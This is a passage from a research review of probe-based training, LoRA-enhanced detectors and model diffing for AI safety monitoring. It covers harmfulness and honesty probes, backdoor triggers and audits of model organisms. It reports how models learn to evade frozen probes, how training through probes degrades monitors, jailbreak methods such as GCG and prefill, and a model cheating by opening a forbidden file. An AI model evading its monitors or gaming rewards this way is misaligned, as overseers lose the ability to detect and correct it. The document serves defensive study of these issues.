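6. The researchers run the 1,500 labelled answers through the updated model and continue training the probe on the new activations. Then they return to step 2.

For example, a token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6. A token at −1 or below adds nothing. The 1 is a margin, so training keeps pushing until a token is clearly on the harmless side and then leaves it alone. The full loss is

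L = L_probe + βL_KL

where β is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. A run lasts 50 updates.

The researchers also tried a "polytope" of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any one of them does. Its loss sums the penalties from all 16.

### Results on harmful requests

StrongREJECT is an automated judge that scores how much usable harmful content an answer contains, from 0 to 1. The researchers picked the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They then tested it on 40 prompts they had not used to select it. They also tried two attacks, GCG, which adds an automatically optimised string to the prompt, and prefill, which starts the model's answer with a compliant phrase. The last column, calculated from the three test scores, shows each model's average as a share of the original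 model's.

| Model and training | Direct request | GCG | Prefill | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, untrained | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Mistral, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 96% |
| Mistral, frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 102% |
| Mistral, refitted linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 96% |
| Mistral, refitted polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Abliterated Llama, untrained | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 100% |
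| Abliterated Llama, DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 95% |
| Abliterated Llama, frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 98% |
| Abliterated Llama, refitted linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 96% |
| Abliterated Llama, refitted polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 100% |

With a frozen probe, the probe loss fell to zero while much of the harmful behaviour remained. Other work has also found that models can learn to escape a fixed monitor. Harmfulness fell sharply on both models when the probe was refitted during training. Fitting a new probe after each update often worked about as well as continuing from the old one, so updating the probe as the model changes seems to matter most.

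The prefill results are more informative than the GCG results because the GCG attack seems to have been weak here. GCG is meant to make a model more harmful, but both untrained models scored lower for harmfulness under it than on direct requests. Prefill left the untrained models about as harmful as before and raised the score of the original Llama, with its refusals intact, from 0.09 to 0.59. The polytope-trained Llama stayed at 0.07. Neither attack took the probe training into account, so these scores don't show how the models would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

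A model can get a low StrongREJECT score without giving a good answer. At the chosen checkpoints, at most 1% of the responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked compliant but contained only placeholders, and many, especially from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. This isn't very surprising, because the probe loss penalises harmful-looking activations without specifying what the model should say instead.

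The researchers also compared probe training with DPO and two steering methods on Mistral, giving each method the same 500 to 5,000 pairs of harmful and benign answers. Steering changes activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. One steering method added a fixed "harmless" direction, and the other moved activations back inside the polytope's safe region. Both gave a worse trade-off between harmfulness and utility than probe training at every dataset size. DPO was also worse with fewer pairs but caught up at 5,000. The comparison controls for the amount of labelled data, but probe training also has the model write new answers after every update.

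The new behaviour persisted after abliteration but not after further fine-tuning. Abliteration, which removes refusals, raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against continuously updated probes by at most 0.07. That makes sense, because those models already hardly refuse anything. But after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the polytope-trained Llama's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama's barely changed. The researchers suggest that the later training may override a small adapter added to an already harmful model, though they didn't test this.

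### Results on honesty

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They trained the probes on Liars' Bench examples in which a model follows an instruction to deceive, and applied the loss to layers 20 to 35. They then tested the model on MASK, a benchmark that asks a model for its belief in a neutral setting and checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. For example, the original model agreed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* existed, but when asked for an article proving that it didn't, the model invented whistleblowers and leaked documents. The polytope-trained model said there was no credible evidence that *T. rex* never existed and described the fossils.

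On 100 MASK prompts, honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a refitted linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope of linear probes. Utility stayed close to the original, and the answers were coherent, unlike many of those in the harmfulness runs. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best MASK score and then reported that same score. For harmfulness, they had used separate prompts for selection and reporting. With 100 prompts and up to 30 checkpoints, some of the gain could be luck, but a rise of 0.16 to 0.28 seems too large for luck alone.

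### Can a monitor still read the model?

The title's claim about monitorability rests on new linear probes, which the researchers trained from scratch on each finished model. The table gives the AUC at the best layer:

| Model and property | Before training | After training on a linear probe | After training on a polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Abliterated Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
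| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These results are good evidence that training didn't erase the distinction. They also held up fairly well on other datasets, where the largest drop was from 0.97 to 0.91.

However, the harmfulness test used answers from BeaverTails, not answers that the trained model wrote. It shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when reading, but a probe could pass this test and still miss the harmful answers that the trained model occasionally produces. In the honesty test, a probe trained on Liars' Bench lost little AUC on MASK, going from 0.73 before the model's training to between 0.69 and 0.72 afterwards, but it had never been good at detecting the kind of dishonesty that the training was meant to reduce.

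A new probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the original probe still works. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the interpretability company that also produced *Features as Rewards*, repeated the harmfulness experiments and then tested the original probe. Within 50 updates, its AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe was frozen or refitted, while a new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually scored harmful answers below safe ones.

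The damage seems to come from how the score enters training. In the refitted-probe method, the gradient passes through the probe into the activations, so an update can lower the score of a given text directly. A developer can instead treat the score as a reward, a plain number attached to each answer, as Prasad and colleagues did. Training then makes high-scoring answers less likely and has no direct incentive to change how the model represents them. Fel and colleagues compared both approaches with DPO. The results for Mistral are below, with harmfulness measured by StrongREJECT on JailbreakBench, the prompt set they used to choose checkpoints:

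| Training | Harmfulness | Original probe's AUC | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.86 | 92% |
| Refitted probe, with gradient | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |

On the abliterated Llama, the original probe's AUC was 0.52 after training with the gradient and 0.85 after training with the reward. The main drawback of training with the reward was that the models refused harmless requests more often.

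These two rows differ in more than the gradient, because the reward used a direction between the average harmful and safe activations instead of a trained probe. But when Fel and colleagues used the original probe as a reward, its AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. They also added the probe penalty to a training loss that didn't act directly on the policy's activations. This lowered the original probe's AUC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each setting had only one run, but together these tests are fairly strong evidence that the gradient causes most of the drop in AUC.

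The same pattern appeared in an experiment on cheating. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle where it could earn full marks by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. After ordinary training, the model opened the file in 100% of attempts, while every version trained with an internal penalty almost never did. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 in training with the gradient, but stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 without it. New linear probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in all cases.

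As with ordinary fine-tuning, rotation alone doesn't explain which probes fail. The direction between the average harmful and average safe activations rotated by up to 62° on Mistral when training went through the probe. It also rotated by about 50° under the frozen-copy reward, which barely affected the original probe.

### The dispute over training on monitors

Many people in AI safety think developers shouldn't train models on interpretability signals at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2022 warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The paper accepts that the practice deserves its bad reputation but defends it conditionally.

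When a model is trained against a probe, an update can lower the probe's score either by reducing the bad behaviour or by making it harder to detect, and the loss rewards both equally. The score therefore stops being independent evidence of whether training worked, just as a test set stops being a fair test once a model is trained on it. Developers can get that evidence from a probe that played no part in training. This matters most for deception, where the outputs may look fine and the activations may be the only other evidence.

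One reply is that all training uses imperfect signals. Developers already train on some behaviour and evaluate the model on other behaviour, so it isn't obvious why they shouldn't do the same with activations. This seems right, but it only means that developers have to divide their signals between training and checking. It leaves open how many internal signals they can train on before too few are left for checking.

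The experiments above show that a probe can lose its accuracy while information about the behaviour remains easy to recover, so a developer can train against one probe and then fit a new one for monitoring. I find this approach convincing for harmful text, which is easy to label. It is less reassuring for a hidden goal, because fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about the goal can't supply them.

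Repeatedly refitting a linear probe and training against it might also lead the model to represent the property in a form that no linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues found this in a small artificial network, where they repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature. When they did so at intervals of 20 steps or more, a linear probe could still explain at least 90% of the feature's variation. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, a linear probe explained under 2%, but a small neural network explained 99%, and the model was still using the feature.

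The language models showed little sign of this, even though the refitted-probe method updates its probe at every step. In the harmfulness experiments, non-linear probes beat new linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUC, and the gap was similar in models trained without any penalty on harm. The artificial-network experiment is also a harsher test, because it removes the feature's direction completely and rewards the network for recovering the feature. Still, its result gives developers a reason to try a non-linear probe before concluding that a property has disappeared.

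The other common proposal is to hold some probes out of training. Wehner and Fritz held out two, whose AUC was 0.947 after fine-tuning with the toxicity penalty and 0.957 after fine-tuning without it. But the penalty barely changed the model's behaviour, so this was an easy test. The results from Fel and colleagues are more worrying, because their original probe deteriorated even when training used refitted probes that had moved away from it. That probe wasn't truly held out, since the refitted probes started from it, but the result suggests that training against one probe can also damage others that measure the same thing.

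A developer could get a more independent check by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and running the new model's answers through it. The old probe still fits the copy because the copy's weights never change. A probe on the copy can detect a harmful answer, but the copy receives only the text. If the new model gives false answers to conceal something it learned in training, the copy has no access to that information. Detecting this kind of deception is the main reason to probe the new model, and none of these experiments tested whether a refitted probe would still detect it.

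## Can an adapter make a probe more sensitive?

An adapter can make a probe better at detecting invented facts. Obeso and colleagues trained adapters together with linear probes, and this improved detection on all five models they tested. A strong KL penalty removed nearly all the measured side effects. There is much less evidence on deception, and it is less encouraging. In one small experiment, an adapter made a probe better at detecting the kind of deception it was trained on and worse at detecting other kinds.

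### Training the probe and the adapter together

Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag made-up facts while the model is still writing, so they needed a label for every token. They collected about 24,000 prompts that invite detailed factual answers on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. (Prasad and colleagues later reused most of these prompts for their reward probes.) After a model answered, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each name, date, number or reference as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. Unsupported and unverifiable items both count as hallucinated, and every token in a marked span of text gets that span's label.

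Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the main training set. Training the detector for Llama-3.1-8B took under two hours on one GPU. Claude's labels contain errors. A person who checked the labels on 50 spans agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% but also flagged 16% of the correct entities.

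The probe reads activations about 95% of the way through the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. All the layers before it have adapters, and training updates the probe and adapters together. The probe converts its score w·h + b into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the token belongs to a hallucinated span.

A span's label can be misleading for its individual tokens. If a model writes "born in 2002" about someone born in 2003, only the last digits are wrong, but all the tokens are labelled as hallucinated. The loss therefore has two parts:

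L_probe = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i·BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in span s)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p when the label y is 1 (hallucinated) and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The first sum covers all tokens. The weight c_i is 10 inside a span and 1 outside, because most tokens are outside. The second sum covers spans and uses only the highest probability in each.

Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. It has correctly flagged the wrong digits, but the token part of the loss is still 2.30 + 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11, or about 7.0 before weighting. The span part is only 0.11 because it uses just the highest score. If the date were correct, the same scores would make the span part 2.30, so the probe has to give every token in a correct span a low score. As ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, the feedback shifts from every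 token to only the highest-scoring token in each span.

A further term limits how much the adapters change the model:

L_total = (1 − λ)L_probe + λL_reg

L_reg is either the usual next-token prediction loss or a KL penalty. *RAGognizer* (2026) similarly trains a hallucination detector and LoRA adapters together, while also training the model on next-token prediction.

### How much detection improved

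These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall at a 10% false-positive rate:

| Test set | AUC, linear probe | AUC, with LoRA | Recall, linear probe | Recall, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% | 72% |
| LongFact++ (more varied prompts) | 0.894 | 0.927 | 70% | 78% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% | 95% |
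| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

On LongFact, the share of hallucinated entities that the probe missed fell from 35% to 28%. If the scores follow bell curves, the increase in AUC corresponds to about 18% more separation between the classes. This is a useful improvement, but with that many misses the probe is still unreliable, and it also flags a tenth of the correct entities. Obeso and colleagues don't consider it ready for production.

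A more flexible detector might learn Claude's labelling habits, which would raise its score on any test that Claude also labelled. The TriviaQA result suggests this doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the labels there come from known correct answers. The improvement also carried over to HealthBench and MATH, which were not in the training data. For the 70B model, recall on MATH fell while AUC rose, but the fall may be noise because the test has only 500 problems. For the 8B model, recall on MATH rose from 57% to 69%.

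Extra trainable weights don't guarantee an improvement. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence contained a hallucination. This barely improved on prompting alone, which had reached AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The token labels and the probe therefore seem to matter a lot. It's less clear whether the model has to change, because the researchers didn't test a larger probe on the unmodified model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) does test one, using LongFact labels.

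### What happens to the model's answers

The adapters are active while the model generates text, so they can change its output. Obeso and colleagues measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, KL is the average divergence from the original model per token. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. AUC is for LongFact.

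| Detector | KL | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no regularisation | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

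Without regularisation, the adapter raised AUC by 0.040 but lowered the model's MMLU score by 7.5 points and made its answers clearly worse. The strong KL penalty kept about 90% of the AUC gain and cut the divergence by 96%, with no measurable loss of quality. The win rate of 52.8% probably doesn't mean the model improved. At λ = 0.9999, where the penalty allows almost no change, the win rate was 46.3%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence of a change in quality.

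The next-token loss worked less well because it rewards the model for predicting the training text, whether or not its predictions stay close to the original model's. Raising λ to 0.5 improved the answers, but the divergence was slightly higher than at 0.01.

The 8B result in the paper's main comparison uses the next-token setting with λ = 0.01. At that setting, the model lost about two-thirds of its head-to-head comparisons with the original. Other models used the same setting by default, so the 70B model's 0.905 may also have come with substantial side effects. The strongly regularised figures are a better guide to what a developer could deploy.

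When the researchers attached the probe to the last layer with light regularisation, they noticed that the models became more cautious, which may look like a welcome side effect. The adapted 70B model named the wrong referee for a football match but added that it couldn't confirm the name. The adapted 8B model cited studies on collagen, then said in its reference list that it couldn't find them. These are anecdotes, and nobody had trained the models to do this. A developer who adds a monitor presumably wants to know about such changes before users see them.

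A low average divergence can also hide rare but large changes. An average of 0.0046 could mean that every token had a small divergence, or that one token in a thousand had a divergence of 4.6 and the rest had none. Arena-Hard wouldn't necessarily reveal a change that occurs only on unusual prompts, so the developer would have to repeat the model's safety tests with the adapter switched on. The developer would also have to retest any other probes on the model, because the KL penalty doesn't keep activations fixed.

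The AUCs have another limitation, which is that the detectors were scoring answers by the original models. An adapted model may make different mistakes. The researchers did run a strongly regularised detector while the adapted model was writing, and had the model answer "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the results for Llama-3.3-70B work out as follows per 1,000 questions:

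| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| Monitoring | 96 | 95 | 809 |

Monitoring removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the right ones. There was no comparison with a plain linear probe, so it's unclear how much the adapter contributed.

### Running the adapter in a separate pass

A developer can avoid the side effects by generating the answer with the original model and switching on the adapter only to check it. The user then gets the original model's answer unchanged, and the adapter needs no KL penalty. The model has to process the answer a second time, but this is faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens at once.

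Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that a LoRA detector on one model can find invented facts in another model's text. They had each of their five detectors score answers by the other four models, and AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on answers by the detector's own model. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), an observer model also checks text that another model wrote, and fine-tuning the observer on 1,000 correct texts improved its hallucination probe. To detect lies about a hidden goal, the checking pass should use the weights of the model under suspicion, because the goal, unlike the accuracy of a date, depends on which model wrote the text.

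The second pass can take less compute. A language model normally stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes these results, so it can't use the ones the base model stored. *Activated LoRA* (2025) applies the adapter only to tokens after a chosen point, so it can reuse everything the base model stored before then. For 2,000 stored tokens and 20 new ones, the attention work grows with 2,000 × 20 instead of 2,020 × 2,020, which is about a hundred times less. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds the method to vLLM, a program for running language models.

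The adapter leaves the activations of the answer's own tokens unchanged, so it can't make those tokens easier to classify. It could only help a monitor that adds a question after the answer and reads the activations there. That would work for a single verdict on the whole answer, but not for the token-by-token flags that Obeso and colleagues wanted.

Anthropic has tested another way to separate the monitor from the model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that training the main model as its own classifier risks side effects and makes the model and the classifier harder to update. They instead retrained a copy of the model's final layer to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The two share all the earlier layers, so the classifier adds only about one layer's worth of computation.

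This classifier did slightly better than a separate model that uses a quarter as much compute as the main one. A linear probe on the unmodified model, which read its activations after a similar question about the prompt, only matched separate models that use 2% to 9% as much. Retraining one layer therefore improved on the linear probe, but retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement, even with about 70,000 training prompts.

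### Training a model to make deception easier to detect

Obeso and colleagues let the probe and the adapter adjust to each other. A developer could also keep the probe fixed and train the model so that its deception is easier for that probe to detect. The training would aim for high probe scores on deceptive answers and low scores on honest ones, which is the reverse of training a model to lower its probe score.

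An informal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B tested this with an Apollo-style deception probe, trained on role-play scenarios in which the model either deceives or is honest. A rank-64 adapter was then trained on the same examples, with a KL penalty, to improve the fixed probe's accuracy. Afterwards the probe did better on held-out role-play examples but worse on other kinds of deception, including some it had previously detected well.

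The adapter had therefore learned more than the individual training examples, but what it learned seems specific to role-play. This isn't very surprising, given how flexible an adapter is. A linear probe on this model has 4,097 trainable numbers, while a rank-64 adapter on just one of the model's 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has 524,288. Reducing the rank helped, and a rank of about 32 worked best, but performance on the other kinds of deception never fully recovered.

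A researcher testing harmfulness probes reported a similarly disappointing result in an online comment. A quickly trained LoRA classifier did worse than a linear probe, possibly because a linear probe could already fit the training data almost perfectly, so the extra capacity mostly led to overfitting.

Both sources are weak. The deception experiment was a learning project on one model, and its author was unsure how to interpret the result. The comment gives no figures, and its writer concedes that better training settings might have changed the outcome. Together they are a reason to test for overfitting, but they don't establish that LoRA probes generalise badly.

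Training an adapter for detectability can align its write directions with the probe direction. One case study examined adapters for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B that were trained to keep frozen harmfulness probes firing when someone tries to disguise a harmful request. Each model had a single rank-64 adapter. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the adapter's 64 write directions captured about half of the probe direction's squared length in the 1B model and two-thirds in the 3B model. That is 15 to 17 times as much as 64 random directions would capture in the 1B model, and 31 to 33 times as much in the 3B model. The strongest write direction had an absolute cosine with the probe of 0.59 to 0.66 in the 1B model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the 3B model, compared with less than 0.02 expected by chance.

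There is no reason to expect such alignment from ordinary fine-tuning. In the formula Δs = γ(w·b)(a·x), the aligned adapters have a large w·b, so even a modest a·x can move the score. But a·x still depends on the input, and the alignment did not make the probes reliable against strong attacks.

### When the extra capacity helps

The successful detectors had far more varied training data than the deception experiment. The number of answers may matter less than one would expect. Obeso and colleagues used only 2,000 answers for each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, and adding LoRA still raised AUC on LongFact by 0.04 to 0.06. But these were long answers with many labelled names and dates, so each one provided many training examples.

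Adding more training examples of one kind does little to make up for a lack of variety. On long answers, linear probes trained only on short trivia answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. On trivia, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on trivia. An adapter can't be expected to close a gap like this, and the role-play result suggests it could widen one, even with a KL penalty.

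The choice of test also affects how well a probe appears to work. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared probes on 29 datasets, each time training on 28 and testing on the one left out. A small neural network had an average AUC of 0.844 within the left-out datasets, but only 0.747 on the pooled scores from all 29. A linear probe reached 0.845 on the pooled scores. The neural network could rank examples within a new dataset, but a score that indicated suspicious behaviour in one dataset could be normal in another. None of these probes used adapters, but an adapter adds much more flexibility than a small neural network, so it could plausibly cause the same problem.

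A developer who wants to use a LoRA probe to detect deception should therefore leave whole kinds of deception out of training, then compare it with a plain linear probe on those kinds, using a threshold fixed in advance. Testing several ranks in the same way would show whether a smaller adapter generalises better. If the linear probe does as well on the unseen kinds, the adapter isn't worth its side effects or the extra compute for a second pass.

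## Do the weight and activation changes reveal what was trained in?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base often reveals the subject of narrow training and can help find a hidden trigger, without labelled examples of the behaviour. This works less well when the training data were varied, and it can't show by itself whether a change is dangerous. A low-rank update gives the auditor fewer directions to inspect, but experiments haven't found LoRA models clearly easier to audit than fully fine-tuned ones.

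### Why compare two models?

An auditor who has the base model can look for what fine-tuning changed by subtracting the base model's weights or activations from those of the fine-tuned model. The subtraction removes most of what the two models share, which leaves much less to search. This approach, called model diffing, doesn't require the auditor to think of a behaviour in advance, as building a probe does.

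In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the string is its trigger. The directions along which the model's activations varied most separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and one for ugly words. These probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly pick out the trigger, whereas a direction taken from the weight change could.

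### Monitoring the weight difference

The method works as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix).
2. Split each difference into read and write directions with singular value decomposition, and keep the 20 strongest write directions. This gives 40 directions per layer.
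3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between that direction and any token's activation.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

For example, suppose the cosines with one direction have stayed between −0.05 and 0.12. A token with a cosine of 0.30 sets off an alert, and the upper limit becomes 0.30. A later token at 0.25 then sets off no alert, so an operator who ignores the first alert may not get another.

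The false-positive rate is at most 2t/n, where t is the number of directions and n − 1 is the number of ordinary conversations already seen. The next ordinary conversation is as likely as any other to have the highest cosine on a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. The backdoor tests used Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and skipped the last three, which leaves 1,160 directions. With ranges set on 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 5%, or 10% if we count the separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because one odd conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once. The bound assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of things.

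The table shows how often the monitor flagged conversations that contained a trigger. The false-positive rates are for ordinary conversations.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
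| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | A rare string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The LoRA models came from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark, and each LoRA row shows results for a single model. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves, and each of those rows is an average over 15 checkpoints. The last row averages five models from a backdoor-finding competition. On these five, a simpler monitor that measured only the size of the activation change caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-positive rate, so the directions of the change matter as well as its size.

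The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model's 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this model scored low because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. This can't be the whole explanation, because a new version with three rare trigger words reached only 70%.

The monitor may be detecting words that were prominent in the training data, whether or not they switch on a harmful behaviour. The backdoors trained with full fine-tuning began to work at around step 250, but for two of the three kinds of trigger the monitor already flagged every triggered conversation at step 100.

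The researchers also tested three models that had undergone "unlearning", fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or a capability. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to answer them with nonsense. It flagged only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a third model. Changing the third model's activations along the monitored directions partly reversed the unlearning, which is evidence that the directions affect its behaviour.

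### Auditing commercial models

Zhong and Raghunathan then applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing each with its developer's base model. They ran a million conversations through each chat model and, for every direction, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines. They had GPT-5.1 summarise each group in at most ten words, then searched the summaries for keywords.

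Emoji appeared in 2.3% of Qwen's summaries, compared with 0.1% of OLMo's and 0.2% of Llama's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method identified the right model but didn't predict that OLMo would use emoji about four times as often as Llama.

All three models had a few directions linked to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The researchers confirmed that about 0.1% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples were about Midjourney. But the keyword "Midjourney" appeared in only one to five of the thousand or so summaries for each model, and the conversations themselves contained such prompts. Running the same search with random directions would show how many matches to expect by chance.

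A topic can also be missing from the summaries even though it was in the training data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples but appeared in none of its summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that these examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. They may be right, but an auditor still can't conclude from a missing direction that a topic was absent from training.

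The method can only find behaviours that occur in the conversations it processes. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, the audit won't find the backdoor.

### Reading the activation difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do not need a relevant conversation. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer, then average the differences across the texts at each of the first five token positions.

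The researchers interpret these average differences in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into the fine-tuned model while it processes a prompt of repeated words, and records which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top predictions included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk to get higher returns.

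The researchers tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, six hid a word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on number sequences. Most of the 33 were fine-tuned with LoRA.

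GPT-5 then acted as an auditor and tried to work out what each model had been trained on. It received the Patchscope words, the steered answers and some results from a similar tool, and it could send prompts to both models. A second model graded GPT-5's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required only the broad subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

| Auditor | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
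|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The often-quoted 91% therefore refers to finding the general subject of the training, which the auditor could mostly do before sending any prompts. An auditor who learns that a model was trained on cake recipes, for example, still has to find out which recipes are wrong.

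### Why the trace exists, and when it fades

Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by always favouring baking-related words, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the average difference with the base model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting.

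Making the training data more varied, by mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents that taught a false fact, weakened the trace. Adding just one web text for every ten documents made it much weaker, and with equal numbers the auditor no longer averaged above grade 2 for any model. The models' belief in the false facts also weakened, most noticeably in Llama-3.2-1B, where the trace and the belief fell together.

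Mixing ordinary chats into the harmful-advice data weakened the trace, but the models remained misaligned. The auditor still did better with the activation differences than without them.

Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in three models. Zhong and Raghunathan did find signs of it in commercial chat models, but they had a million conversations to help interpret the directions.

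Many model organisms may be unrealistic because researchers usually create them with a small dataset about one behaviour, whereas a commercial developer trains on many subjects at once. An auditing method that works on these organisms may do much worse on commercial models. The problem could also affect the hidden-goal organisms that Cooney and colleagues used to test lie detectors, since each was trained on data centred on one behaviour. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the behaviour.

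### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

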